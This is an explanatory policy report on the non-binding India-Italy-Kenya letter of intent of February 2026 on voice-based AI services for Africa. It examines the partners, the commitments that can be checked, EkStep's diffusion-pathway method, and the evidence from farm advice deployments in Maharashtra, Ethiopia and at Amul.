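# The India, Italy and Kenya partnership on AI for Africa

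## What India, Italy and Kenya agreed

The India, Italy and Kenya partnership on AI for Africa is an arrangement between an Indian foundation, an Italian ministry and a Kenyan ministry to build AI services for African users and help other countries reuse the ones that work. The partners signed a letter of strategic intent, which sets out what they plan to do together but is not legally binding. They announced it on 19 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Most of the planned services would work by voice. A farmer or shopkeeper could ask a question aloud in Swahili, for example, and hear the answer in the same language, even with a poor internet connection.

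The summit ran from 16 to 20 February. Britain, South Korea and France had hosted earlier AI summits, and India's Press Information Bureau presented this one as the first in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. National control over AI was a major theme. The policy institute Research ICT Africa, in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), counted 88 countries that committed to frameworks for "interoperable, sovereign AI" and for public digital systems that work across borders. The parties to the three-way letter, a much smaller agreement, concluded it on the margins of the summit, at the Italian pavilion.

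Preparation had begun in Kenya. On 9 and 10 February the Kenyan and Italian governments held the Nairobi AI Forum with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). More than 500 people attended, and the organisers announced a grant of supercomputer time for African developers. The Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports that Kenyan, Italian and Indian partners were already "starting to work together" on uses for AI. The Italian ambassador, Vincenzo Del Monaco, spoke of a roadmap that Kenya and Italy would take to Delhi.

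### The partners

EkStep Foundation, the Indian party, is a non-profit that develops open-source technology. Its co-founder Nandan Nilekani led the creation of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. EkStep takes the same approach to AI, which is to build a common base once and let many organisations build services on it. It does this work largely through its People+ai initiative.

Kenya's party to the agreement is the Directorate of Digital Economy and Emerging Technologies, part of the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. Italy's is the Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy, the country's industry ministry, which acts through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development.

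Most of the partnership's money, computing power and contacts with companies pass through the Hub. It grew out of Italy's 2024 presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, whose leaders endorsed it. Italy's industry minister, Adolfo Urso, launched it in Rome on 20 June 2025, and his ministry leads it together with UNDP. The Italian Embassy in Nairobi lists five areas of work: data, low-carbon computing, talent, trust and financing. Keyzom Ngodup Massally, the UNDP official who directs the Hub, explained its purpose at a Delhi session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Collaborative AI Network* (2026). UNDP had found that data and computing power were scarce in the countries where it worked, and the Hub was meant to bring in resources from G7 countries willing to focus on parts of Africa.

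The Hub's membership has grown from 14 African partner countries to 18: Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gabon, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritania, Morocco, Mozambique, the Republic of the Congo, Rwanda, Senegal, Tanzania, Tunisia and Zambia. According to Capital FM's *Africa* (2026), Kenya's foreign ministry still referred to 14 countries in September 2026, when it announced Italian spending on AI infrastructure. Companies from non-member countries can also take part. For example, the Ugandan company Crane AI Labs supplies part of the partnership's voice technology.

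The Hub builds on the Mattei Plan, the Italian government's framework for economic cooperation with African countries. The plan is named after Enrico Mattei, who built up Italy's state oil company after the Second World War and offered oil-producing countries better terms than his competitors did. It covers agriculture, health, education, water, energy and infrastructure. Italian officials present AI, which is not on that list, as a tool that serves all of these areas. Urso has described the Hub as a way to pursue development goals by "leveraging the private sector and market-driven projects", which helps to explain why an industry ministry runs it instead of an aid agency.

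Officials also place the letter under a second framework, though it fits this one less closely. The Italian and Indian governments' *Italy-India Joint Strategic Action Plan 2025-2029* (2024), which prime ministers Giorgia Meloni and Narendra Modi adopted in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, has ten chapters on subjects from defence to film co-production. It mentions artificial intelligence in one line, beside telecoms and the digitalisation of services, as a field for industrial partnerships "in both countries", and does not mention Africa. The plan got Italy and India used to working together on technology, but the African project was an addition to it.

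### Terms used in voice AI

EkStep's contribution to the partnership is VoicERA, open-source software that passes sound and text between the programs handling a phone call, quickly enough for the conversation to feel natural. Engineers call this job orchestration. Suppose a maize farmer calls an advice line and asks in Swahili why her plants' leaves are turning yellow. Speech recognition (ASR) turns her speech into text. A language model, a program that produces text, writes an answer, ideally from farming advice that an agronomist has checked. Speech synthesis (TTS) then turns the answer into speech.

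If the first stage goes wrong, the others answer a question the farmer never asked. Researchers therefore measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

If she speaks ten words and the transcript gets one wrong and leaves one out, the rate is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The measure counts every word equally, so a wrong pesticide name raises the rate by the same amount as a missing "please".

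Developers first train a model by adjusting it on large amounts of data, then run it to answer requests, which is called inference. Both use graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one GPU, so a hundred GPUs running for ten hours use a thousand GPU hours. Developers pay a large amount for training once or a few times, then a little for each request for as long as the service runs. Where the network is unreliable, they may want to run the model on the phone itself. To make it smaller, they use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the storage to a quarter but reduces accuracy somewhat.

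The partners use two terms that are easy to confuse, "use case" and "AI diffusion pathway". A use case is one defined job for an AI service, such as answering farmers' questions about crop disease by phone. An AI diffusion pathway is the material from a finished deployment that helps the next adopter. EkStep Foundation's *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026) requires each pathway to have two parts: a step-by-step guide to how the deployment was done, and a kit of reusable material such as code, tests and safety rules. A service can therefore run well without producing a pathway, and the partners have set separate numerical targets for the two.

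A digital public good is openly licensed software, data or content that others may reuse and adapt. Digital public infrastructure is a shared system that many services depend on, such as India's instant payment network, which shops and banks use. Sovereign AI means that a country keeps meaningful control over the data, models, computers and rules behind its AI. People disagree about how much control is enough, and the partners have not agreed on their own definition.

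### What is in the letter

The letter does not appear to be public. Outsiders have to infer its contents from official releases and press reports, which overlap but do not fully agree.

*India, Italy, and Kenya Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Adoption Across Africa* (2026), from Kenya's Ministry of ICT, gives the fullest official account of the aims. The partners will design and deploy AI services in agriculture, health, education, livelihoods and public services. They will work with local companies and public bodies on voice services, with attention to places with poor connectivity, local languages and data ownership. They will also share what the ministry calls "horizontal enablers", such as multilingual voice models and affordable computing, which every sector needs and no single project should have to pay for alone. This work contributes to a wider campaign, with other members, for 100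 diffusion pathways by 2030.

The economic reasoning behind the shared part is sound enough. A speech recogniser that understands Swahili is as useful to a clinic as to a seed merchant, but neither could easily justify the cost of training one. If the partners supply it once, each new service needs only its own content and a connection to the institution responsible for its answers. How well this works depends on how much of a project's cost is common to all sectors, which cannot be determined from the letter.

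The Kenyan ministry's account omits two of the most concrete commitments. The Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Italy, India, and Kenya strengthen collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the three countries will set up a working group to "guide and monitor the first 15 use cases". iAfrica, a news site, adds that the group will coordinate with each country's national strategies and that the agreement calls for launching the use cases "as early as 2026".

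That wording gives a start date but no end date. IANS's *AI pact between Italy, India and Kenya to boost inclusive innovation*, an Indian agency's summary of a Nigerian outlet's report, presents the commitment as 15 pilot applications by the end of 2026. It also presents the 100 pathways, a worldwide target, as around 100 projects in Africa. The official releases support neither change. The fair reading is that the partners promised to begin work on 15 use cases from 2026, not to finish 15 services by December.

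The Italian Embassy in New Delhi's *Hon'ble Minister of Industry and Research, Adolfo Urso* adds that the partners will promote infrastructure, operating models and skills that take AI services from pilot to full scale. None of these accounts mentions a budget for the letter, a division of costs or a list of the 15 use cases.

### Who signed, and what "non-binding" means

Eva Spina signed for Italy as chair of the Hub's steering group at the industry ministry, and Mary Kerema signed for Kenya as the government's secretary for ICT, the digital economy and emerging technologies. Shankar Maruwada, EkStep's chief executive, signed on the Indian side. According to Kenya's Ministry of ICT, three ministers witnessed the signing: Urso, William Kabogo Gitau of Kenya and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister of electronics and information technology.

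Much of the press reported the signing differently. iAfrica said that the three ministers formalised the agreement themselves, and put the signing on a Wednesday, although 19 February was a Thursday. Decode39's *Italy, India and Kenya launch AI alliance as Rome seeks bigger role* described an accord bringing together three ministries, including India's. The Italian embassy in Nairobi wrote that the ministers "represented" their countries, which fits either version. The Indian news agency ANI, in the Times of Oman's *India, Italy, Kenya announce AI trilateral partnership* (2026), named Nilekani, Urso and Kabogo as the dignitaries present and did not mention Vaishnaw. He was probably there, since one of the parties lists him by name and ANI did not claim to give a full list, but witnessing the signing would not have placed any obligation on him.

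The Italian and Kenyan governments are partners through their ministries, while the Indian government, on the public evidence, is supportive but not a partner. EkStep can offer its software, staff and experience of Indian deployments, but it cannot commit India's public computing facilities, development budget or diplomats. EkStep's own list of the founders of the 100-pathways campaign includes the governments of Italy, Kenya and Ethiopia but not India's.

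The Indian government has since moved closer to the idea. During the summit, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at Vaishnaw's ministry, announced that India would share its AI infrastructure and models with other countries of the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships*. Three months later, in the *Italy-India Joint Declaration* (2026), Modi and Meloni agreed to collaborate on AI "including in third countries" and to pursue three-way projects with African partners in fields that include AI, agriculture, education and healthcare. None of the declaration's 39 paragraphs mentions the February letter, EkStep, the Hub or Kenya. The declaration gives political support to this kind of work but does not make India responsible for the 15 use cases.

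The Italian embassy in New Delhi calls the document a "technical" letter of intent and says it is non-binding. If EkStep stopped maintaining VoicERA, or the Italian ministry gave its supercomputer time to someone else, the other parties could not go to court or claim a penalty. Any of the three parties can leave at any time. The letter could not easily have been a treaty, because treaties are agreements between states or international organisations, and EkStep is a private foundation.

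There are reasonable arguments for using a letter without legal force. It needs no vote in parliament, it lets a foundation take part alongside two ministries, and it can change as the partners learn which services people use. Others at the summit deliberately made the same choice. Saurabh Garg, who chaired its working group on access to AI resources, proposed a platform for sharing computing power, data, models and talent, and described it as voluntary and free of commitments. The disadvantage is that the whole arrangement depends on the partners' continued interest. Specific promises have to be made in separate contracts, such as a grant of computing time or a company's agreement with a bank, and those contracts bind only the people who sign them.

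The working group takes the place of enforcement, and on paper it is weak. The parties would be monitoring themselves, and none of the accounts of the signing names the group's members, specifies how often it will meet or mentions a duty to publish its findings.

### Infrastructure or voice services

The Italian and Kenyan announcements could give readers different ideas of what the three sides had agreed. The Italian embassy in Nairobi said the purpose was to advance collaboration "in the sector of AI infrastructure", and the Italian embassy in New Delhi also wrote of developing AI infrastructure in Africa. Both embassies mention voice AI in African languages further down, as an area for particular attention. Kenya's Ministry of ICT put voice services in the subtitle of its announcement and described computing as a way to make them cheaper.

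This could simply reflect each side promoting its own contribution, since an Italian diplomat would naturally emphasize Italy's supercomputer. *India, Italy and Africa unite to bring voice AI* (2026), published three months later by the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, describes the division of labour. India supplies VoicERA and a method for choosing uses. Italy supplies time on Leonardo, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, which the university consortium CINECA runs in Bologna. African companies supply the speech and language models and the knowledge of how local people use their phones.

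The difference still affects how to judge the results. An infrastructure agreement succeeds if African developers end up with more computing power, and most people would expect some of the machines to be in Africa. For an agreement on voice services, success means that people call and get useful answers, wherever the machines are. The partners could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Diplomats involved in the negotiations told Decode39 that they wanted small, modular installations suited to local energy supply and demand, which they call "right-sized AI", rather than the giant data centres of richer countries. This narrows the meaning of infrastructure but leaves open who will build the installations and where.

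Official Italian descriptions have since moved closer to the Kenyan one, though not completely. In March 2026 the Italian Embassy in Nairobi described the letter in a release as an agreement to accelerate voice-enabled AI. By June Italy's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was calling the whole partnership "Voice AI Pathways" in *AI Hub for Sustainable Development* (2026). But that same month Antonio Bartoli, Italy's ambassador to India, told ANI that the three countries had signed so that Italian supercomputers could support more uses of AI in Africa, as the Kenya Star reported in *India, Italy can expand cooperation in Africa through AI Hub* (2026).

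### Why each country joined

Italian officials have said the most about their reasons for the agreement. Urso said that it "consolidates" cooperation among the three countries and that they would turn it into concrete projects for sustainable development. He called India a key partner for Italy in AI and insisted that both North and South must benefit from the technology. The Italian embassy in New Delhi was more open about the national interest, saying that Urso's visit had strengthened Italy's position as a privileged partner of India. Urso was also interested in trade, and according to Decode39's *Italy bets on India to double exports by 2029*, he promoted the Hub as a way to expand industrial and technological partnerships in Africa.

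Decode39 goes further than the officials do on the record. It interprets the letter as linking Italy's policy of closer ties with India to its policy of engaging with Africa more through business than aid. Meloni wants Italy to be Europe's gateway to Africa, and the letter lets Rome argue that middle-sized powers can shape the rules for AI while the United States and China compete over them. This interpretation is plausible and fits what Italian ministers do, but it relies on unnamed officials and diplomats, so it partly reflects how they want others to see the agreement.

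India's clearest statements are about AI in general. Modi told the summit that AI must become a tool for inclusion, "especially in the Global South", and that it benefits the world only when its code is open. After meeting Meloni in May, he said that the two countries had agreed to work on concrete projects in Africa (PMIndia, *Press statement by the PM during the joint press statement*). Nilekani, who speaks for EkStep's thinking and not for the government, wants India to become "the use-case capital of the world", as Outlook India reported in *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026). India can lead in that sense by knowing better than others how to make AI useful to a hundred million farmers, not by building the most powerful models, and in Africa it can show that this knowledge applies outside India. Decode39 sees this as a bid for influence by India, which has built public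 digital systems at home and wants to export its way of governing them and help set the standards for sovereign AI. The accounts of the signing do not quote Vaishnaw, who might have confirmed or denied this.

Kenya's stated reasons are economic. Philip Thigo, the country's special envoy on technology, told the Nairobi forum that the partnership with Italy was moving beyond traditional aid, towards "the co-creation of future economic capability". In September the foreign ministry told Capital FM that African countries needed the ability to take part in the AI economy and should not "remain dependent on external technologies". It also expected investment and jobs. Commentators also point to regional rivalry. Decode39 thinks Kenya wants to be the base from which companies roll out AI across Africa, and the Nigerian report that IANS summarised calls Kenya a gateway to the continent.

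These statements are not fully independent. Del Monaco, Thigo and Massally wrote joint opinion articles around the time of the forum, so the Italian, the Kenyan and the UN official were repeating an agreed message when they spoke of co-creation in place of aid.

The three countries also benefit at different times. The signing itself gave Italy and India much of the standing they gain from the partnership, and in May they raised their relations to a "Special Strategic Partnership" before anyone had published a list of use cases. Kenya will benefit later, and only if companies build services that people use and pay for, so it has the strongest reason of the three to press for delivery. Kenya joined to become less dependent on foreign technology, but at first it will rely on an Italian supercomputer and Indian software.

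### Which promises an outsider can check

Several other figures mentioned alongside the letter come from separate agreements. The Hub aims to support more than 200 innovators by 2028. At the Nairobi forum, UNDP and the Hub began designing an investment programme of up to 10 billion dollars with the African Development Bank, and an Italian company, Harmonic Innovation Group, announced a fund of 50 million euros. According to officials and the press, the letter itself makes the following promises.

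| Promise | Deadline | What an outsider could look for | What the partners left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 first use cases | "As early as 2026" (iAfrica); end of 2026 (IANS) | A list with each service's operator, country and starting date | Whether a stage demonstration or a small trial counts |
| A three-country working group | None | Names of members, dates of meetings, published findings | Whether it has to report in public |
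| Services in five sectors | None | At least one working service in each | Whether all five must have one |
| Voice services in African languages | None | A number to call or an app to install, tested by native speakers | Which languages, and how accurate |
| Services for places with poor connectivity | None | The same test with a weak signal or none | Whether "poor" includes no connection at all |
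| Shared voice models | None | Models to download, with a licence that allows reuse | Who may use them, and for what |
| Affordable computing | None | A published price per GPU hour or per request | Affordable for whom |
| A contribution to 100 pathways | 2030 | Guides and toolkits in a public collection | How many of the 100 these three partners owe |

Only the first and last rows have both a number and a date, and even those leave the partners some leeway. The middle rows describe things that either exist or do not, so a journalist with a phone and help from a Swahili speaker could check many of them in an afternoon.

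The rest of the language can't be checked as it stands. Kenya's Ministry of ICT speaks of improving "lives of billions of people", which is more people than live in Africa. "Trusted", "inclusive" and "Africa-led" could each be tested if the partners said what would count as failure, measured for instance by the share of callers who act on the advice or the share of a project's budget that an African organisation controls. "Sovereign" matters most, because it is in the announcement's title and is the main thing supposed to distinguish this partnership from buying a service from a large American or Chinese company. To test it, an outsider would have to know who owns the recordings of callers' voices, where the models run, and whether Kenya could keep a service going after a partner withdrew.

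## Choosing uses and copying deployments that already work

The partners want to copy AI services that already reach many people, rather than design every African service from scratch. They plan to do this using the diffusion pathways that earlier builders leave behind. Nearly all of EkStep's evidence for this method comes from three farm services, two in India and one in Ethiopia.

The campaign for 100 pathways by 2030 came together quickly. Shalini Kapoor, EkStep's chief strategist, told a Delhi session transcribed by Digital Watch that a few people had met "a couple of weeks back" and read Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread. In EkStep Foundation's summary of Ding's research, the electric dynamo took fifty years to produce widespread economic gains because each adopter had to work out alone how to organise around it. The founders hope written guides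 will help AI produce such gains sooner.

EkStep now lists twelve founders: Anthropic, Google's foundation, the Gates Foundation, UNDP, the governments of Ethiopia, Italy and Kenya, the Kenyan company Qhala, the think tanks Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation, the engineering institute IIIT-Bangalore, and EkStep itself. Members do not have to contribute money, and EkStep asks them mainly for knowledge and time.

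### When a pathway counts

A pathway has two parts, a guide and a toolkit. The guide, which EkStep calls a deployment playbook, explains who had to be involved, which design choices mattered, how the builders kept the trust of institutions and how they brought in staff and users. The toolkit includes code, tests, and templates for data agreements, procurement plans and training material. Its safety rules must come with a record of known failures and the conditions for pausing a service.

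Unlike a case study, a pathway is written for the next adopter. A case study of a farm service might record that the state persuaded its weather office to share forecasts, while a pathway should contain the agreement they used, with notes on what another country would have to change. EkStep accepts material as a pathway only if it makes the next adopter's work easier.

A deployment counts towards EkStep's target of 100 when its documentation is complete enough for another organisation to use "as a genuine starting point". EkStep also wants the deployments to be distinct, validated and spread across different sectors, places and kinds of organisation, so a few well-funded projects would not be enough, however well documented. It promises to report progress publicly through a shared repository.

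The rule for counting pathways is sensible but loose. EkStep does not say who validates a pathway or how, and a pathway can count before anyone has used it. Under a stricter rule, a pathway would count only after an outside team had launched a service with it.

### The Use Case Adoption Framework

To decide what a service should do, EkStep uses the Use Case Adoption Framework, which Kapoor and Lall (2026), in *AI Adoption Journey for Population Scale*, published through Carnegie India. Their complaint is that organisations buy a chatbot and then look for a purpose. They start instead with three questions about one use:

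1. Persona: who will use the service, and what must be true for that person to trust it?
2. Purpose: which problem does it solve?
3. Pathway: what would it take to get from a good pilot to a service for a whole population?

For a Kenyan service, the persona might be a bean farmer in Embu County with a basic phone. Her purpose is to decide when to plant, because the rains are late. The third question then covers whether the service works in her language and over an ordinary call, and which institution answers for bad advice. ("Pathway" here means the route to full scale, not the guide and toolkit.)

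The next step is to ask the same questions about many services and separate the needs they share from those specific to each. Kapoor and Lall find five recurring needs: usable data, languages, voice, changes to people's jobs, and guardrails (limits on what the system may do and rules for when a human takes over). These are the "horizontal enablers" in the Kenyan ministry's announcement. Kapoor and Lall would measure progress by the number of services working reliably instead of the number of pilots.

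The framework works well as a checklist but is less useful for choosing between two reasonable ideas, because it has no scores or weights. A clinic service and a crop service could both have a clear persona and purpose, and a ministry that could fund only one would need another way to decide.

EkStep's March note also cites the framework for a finding from a study of "hundreds of AI use cases". Technology reportedly made up roughly 30% of what reaching scale required, and data, language support, staff, accountability and organisational alignment made up the other 70%. Kapoor and Lall's article does not include this figure, a list of the cases or an account of how anyone measured them. It is also unclear whether the 30% is a share of a project's budget, its staff time, its list of obstacles or something else, and each could give a different figure. EkStep counts language support as non-technical,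 though training software to understand a language with few recordings is technical work.

The general point has better support than the 30% figure. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services that separate teams built in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar with Gates Foundation money. All the teams had to put a great deal of continuing work into finding, checking and updating farming advice. Sunil Wadhwani, whose institute builds AI for Indian ministries, told the summit that the institute had spent its first years developing good models that hardly anyone used. But Collis and colleagues also report persistent technical problems with slow replies and smaller languages. "Most of the work is not the model" is a fair summary of this experience, but the 30% figure should not be used for budgeting.

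### Nine months in Maharashtra

EkStep's story begins with MahaVISTAAR, an app that the government of Maharashtra, a large state in western India, launched on 21 May 2025. A farmer registers with a mobile number, selects a village and asks questions by voice in Marathi or Hindi. The app gives weather forecasts, market prices and crop advice, and farmers can send a photograph of a sick plant.

MahaVISTAAR uses OpenAgriNet, a shared open-source design for farm information services. The design limits how much the language model answers from memory, because what a model learned in training may be out of date. The software works out what the farmer needs and fetches it from the institution responsible. Jagadish Babu, in *OpenAgriNet*, a slide deck by EkStep's chief operating officer, gives the example of a farmer who asks whether her wheat is at risk of disease this week. The software takes three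 steps:

1. It gets the district's weather from the meteorological department: 82% humidity, 18 to 24 degrees and four foggy days.
2. It gets the crop's growth stage from a satellite monitoring service.
3. It compares both with the conditions for disease in the national agricultural research council's database.

The answer is that the risk of yellow rust, a fungus, is high. She should inspect the field in two or three days and spray only if she finds lesions. The software matches the records by district, crop and season, so it does not need her name.

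According to EkStep, building the service took nine months and 30 partner organisations, and the AI model was the smaller part of the effort. The team had to get government bodies, research institutes and field staff to agree, handle Marathi dialects and catch errors such as wrong dosages before farmers heard them. Elets eGov, an Indian trade publication, reported that the service drew on OpenAgriNet, the national AI mission and Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, so EkStep's description of it as built from scratch is slightly overstated. Few African countries have an equivalent of Bhashini.

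Published figures for the app's reach differ. Nilekani said in February 2026 that 2.5 million farmers had downloaded it, and EkStep's note in March put users at over 3 million of the state's 16 million farmers. In June, Pawar (2026) reported in *AI Farmer*, a local newspaper article, that the app had just passed 1 million downloads. Part of the gap may come from counting different things. Pawar's figures for six districts add up to about 475,000 registrations, and the same average across all 36 districts would give about 2.9 million. Maharashtra has also added a telephone service, which needs no download. None of these figures measures how many farmers returned to ask another question.

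### Three months in Ethiopia, three weeks at Amul

Ethiopia's Agricultural Transformation Institute, a government body, launched Ethiopia OpenAgriNet on 3 February 2026. Nilekani told the Delhi summit on 20 February that Ethiopia "did the same thing in three months", according to Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026). The service was operational within three months, according to EkStep's note.

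Accounts from those doing the work suggest the project is less finished. The main contractor, the Indian company Protean eGov Technologies, dates the purchase order to 9 January 2026 in its stock exchange filing *Clarification/Confirmation on news item* (2026). Nilekani spoke only six weeks later, so the three months must have begun before the order. The contract is worth 250 million rupees and runs for 17 months, according to Chola Securities' *Protean Egov Technologies Bags Rs 25-Cr Order For Ethiopia Agriculture Dpi Project*. That takes it to the middle of 2027. At the launch, an ATI director told the state news agency ENA (2026) that the platform "will deliver" advice, finance and links to markets. AsheNews' *Ethiopia launches OpenAgriNet to transform farmers access to markets and finance* reported that the first rollout would concentrate on basic infrastructure.

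The Ethiopian project is also broader than Maharashtra's app, with unique identity numbers for farmers and farms, combined records on crops, soil and livestock, and a connection to the national digital ID. According to Protean eGov Technologies' *The ATI, in partnership with COSS and Protean eGov Launch Ethiopia OpenAgriNet* (2026), it should reach millions of farmers by 2032. Read charitably, the three months refer to a first working version of the advice service. Ethiopia also had its own experience to draw on. ATI's existing advice platforms serve 6.8 million users, according to Addis Fortune's *ATI Expands Commercial Farming, Youth Jobs, Digital Agriculture Push*, and the non-profit Digital Green had already built a farm chatbot in Amharic and Afaan Oromo.

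The third service, Sarlaben, belongs to Amul, a dairy cooperative in the Indian state of Gujarat. It answers questions about cattle and milk, and EkStep reports that it took three weeks. Amul Dairy (2026) dates the launch to 11 February 2026. Amul already had most of what Maharashtra had to assemble. DairyNews7x7's *Amul Launches 'Sarlaben' AI to Empower 36 Lakh Dairy Producers* (2026) lists records of 2 billion milk transactions a year and veterinary histories for nearly 30 million cattle. Because Amul owns its data and deals with its members every day, it did not need agreements with 30 organisations. EkStep's figure of 3.6 million farmers served is about the size of the cooperative's membership, not a count of users.

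### Does shared learning explain the speed?

EkStep's note reports time savings of 67% for Ethiopia and 97% for Amul. The Ethiopian figure is right, since the time fell from nine months to three. For Amul, it fell from nine months, or about 39 weeks, to three weeks, which is a saving of 92%. A 97% saving would mean finishing in just over a week. The note's summary, "over 90%", is accurate, and the error hardly matters to the argument.

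EkStep attributes Amul's speed to two complete rounds of earlier learning, in Maharashtra and Ethiopia. But if the three weeks ended at the launch on 11 February, work began around 21 January, 12 days after Protean received its order and before Ethiopia's launch. In that case, the Ethiopian round was not yet complete, though Amul's team may have learned from the preparations for it.

The trend also has other explanations. EkStep selected the three cases itself, and they are different jobs: a state-wide service with many institutions, a national data platform, and an assistant for one cooperative. Babu's slides show services for Bihar and for all of India that share the same design. EkStep could strengthen its case by publishing how long those took.

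AI models also improved during the period. The teams that Collis and colleagues followed started in late 2023 and had to write their own software to decide when a question needed a weather forecast. Newer models can request outside data themselves, and Collis and colleagues expect the hand-built modules to become obsolete. A team starting in 2026 would have had less to build even without drawing on the work in Maharashtra.

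The same people were also involved throughout. EkStep helped with all three services, and Amul thanked EkStep's team for developing the app with it. This is decent evidence that an experienced team gets faster, but weaker evidence that an outside team, the intended user of a pathway, could do the same from a written guide. Testing that would require comparing a team that builds from the published material without EkStep's help to a similar team that has neither.

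The best support for reuse comes from outside EkStep's three cases. Opportunity International, a charity that had been developing its own advice service, joined the Gates-funded group late and worked with the software company Gooey.ai. Gooey.ai reused parts it had developed with Digital Green, and Collis and colleagues report that this helped the charity move substantially faster, first in Malawi and then in Kenya. However, the charity got the know-how by working with a company that had done the work before, rather than from a document.

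Time to launch is a poor measure of a public service. Ama Krushi, a farm advice service in the Indian state of Odisha, had 3.2 million farmers when its builder, the non-profit PxD, handed it to the government in 2022. By 2025 it had close to 7 million, according to PxD (2025). Local ownership and steady funding over those years probably mattered more than how quickly the service launched.

A fast launch also doesn't show that farmers benefit. Showing that takes trials. Parag Dabhade, technology chief of Maharashtra's own farm AI centre, told GovInsider in *India's Maharashtra state rethinks agritech as an ecosystem, not isolated apps* that what matters is whether the advice helps farmers make better decisions, not how many download the app. There are few independent accounts of the three services. One encouraging opinion comes from a single user, the head of a farmers' company, who told Pawar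 that voice made MahaVISTAAR easy to use even for people with little schooling and asked for a WhatsApp version that could read soil tests.

### What Kenya could reuse

A Kenyan team could probably reuse most of the software but much less of what farmers hear. The table breaks down a typical farm service.

| Part of the service | What could come from India | What Kenya would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
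| Software connecting callers, models and data | Most of the code and design | Connections to Kenyan phone networks and databases |
| Crop advice | A format and a checking procedure | Advice on Kenyan crops and conditions, checked by local agronomists |
| Weather, soil and prices | The method of fetching current data | Kenyan forecasts, soil maps and market prices |
| Languages | Methods of collecting and testing speech | Swahili and smaller languages, with local names for crops and pests |
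| Field staff | Training outlines | Trained officers with time to help farmers |
| Phone channels | Designs for calls, apps and messaging | Agreements with local operators, at prices the service can afford |
| Safety | A list of known failures and ways to test for them | Rules for products sold in Kenya, and a person to refer callers to |

Crop advice should come first. Collis and colleagues recommend that builders secure their sources before choosing a channel or technology, because access often depends on partnerships and contracts. Most teams used dozens of sources, some more than 100, including manuals from Kenya's agricultural research organisation, KALRO. Qualified people had to read even the free material to remove advice that was old or wrong.

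Offering only the easiest languages leaves out some of the people who most need help. The teams found Swahili fairly straightforward, but Gikuyu, another major Kenyan language, was much harder. Even in well-supported languages, systems made mistakes with farming terms. One system turned a Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" into "mosquitoes" and then searched for the wrong thing. A Kenyan team could copy the method for finding such errors but would have to compile its own list.

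Field officers are scarce in both countries, with more than 750 farmers per officer in India and more than 1,000 in Kenya. Where officers have smartphones, a service could be built for them to use on farmers' behalf, which would avoid the cost of running several channels. Otherwise, the service must work over ordinary phone lines to reach many women and older farmers, and that requires a local telecom operator. Safaricom, Kenya's largest operator, has a farm subsidiary called DigiFarm, which took part in one of the five services.

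A copied registration system could exclude some farmers. The Indian scientist Soumya Swaminathan warned in Digital Watch's *AI for agriculture Scaling Intelegence for food and climate resiliance* that women farmers often lack land documents, so AI systems built on existing records may miss them. A Kenyan service could avoid this problem by giving general advice without asking for a farm ID.

### How to rank the candidates

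The Indian blogger gulzar05 (2026) argues that governments should start where no regulator or established interest stands in the way, where people lack information, and where they want the service for their own reasons. Success there makes it politically easier to move into harder sectors. This rule puts farm advice ahead of health, which is roughly the order EkStep has followed. But gulzar05 also doubts that AI for particular sectors will be reliable enough for wide use any time soon, "if ever". Even the lowest of MahaVISTAAR's adoption figures are evidence that people will use such a service, but they don't show that it is reliable.

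Wadhwani's institute began to reach large numbers of people only after it asked ministries about their priorities, worked with them from the first day and put its tools into systems that officials already used. He also found that orders from above were not enough, and that teachers and health workers had to want the tool because it made their work easier.

The user must also be able to act on the answer. Even a perfect fertiliser recommendation is little use to someone who cannot buy fertiliser. In a survey of more than 800 farmers across the five services, half of those who had not followed the advice cited a lack of money or supplies.

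Four possible Kenyan uses show how these tests work together. Advice on when to plant beans does well on all of them because farmers want it, planting calendars and forecasts exist, the advice works in Swahili, and a farmer can change her planting date for free. Pesticide advice uses much of the same equipment, but a wrong dose could hurt someone, so it should come later, with answers limited to approved text. Help with farm loans needs a lender, personal records and a way to include women without land papers. Advice on medical symptoms should wait longest. Trevor Mundel, who heads global health at the Gates Foundation, told the summit that a health recommendation from a system nobody can inspect is "almost never adequate".

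Another reason to put a planting service first is that it would provide a phone line, a tested Swahili speech recogniser and working relations with a ministry, all of which the letter's other sectors also need.

### Shared guides or scaling hubs

Mundel also proposed a different remedy for pilots that never grow. He described thousands of small projects, some funded by the Gates Foundation, whose promoters separately approach the ministries of agriculture, health, education and finance, often with their own digital systems. The foundation therefore supports "scaling hubs", partnerships in which a government gets money to pick promising pilots and expand them. There are two hubs in India and one each in Rwanda, Nigeria and Senegal, and he said Kenya would be next.

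EkStep's Maruwada, who chaired the session, wants knowledge to spread more freely. He compared the first successful deployment to Hillary's climb of Everest, after which it would be foolish to hide the route. He argued that adopters should choose from many pathways, whether companies or governments lead them. Mundel accepted that there is "something good" about ideas spreading at random, but said governments had told him they would reach scale faster if someone channelled the effort. Maruwada conceded that there was a tension between the two approaches.

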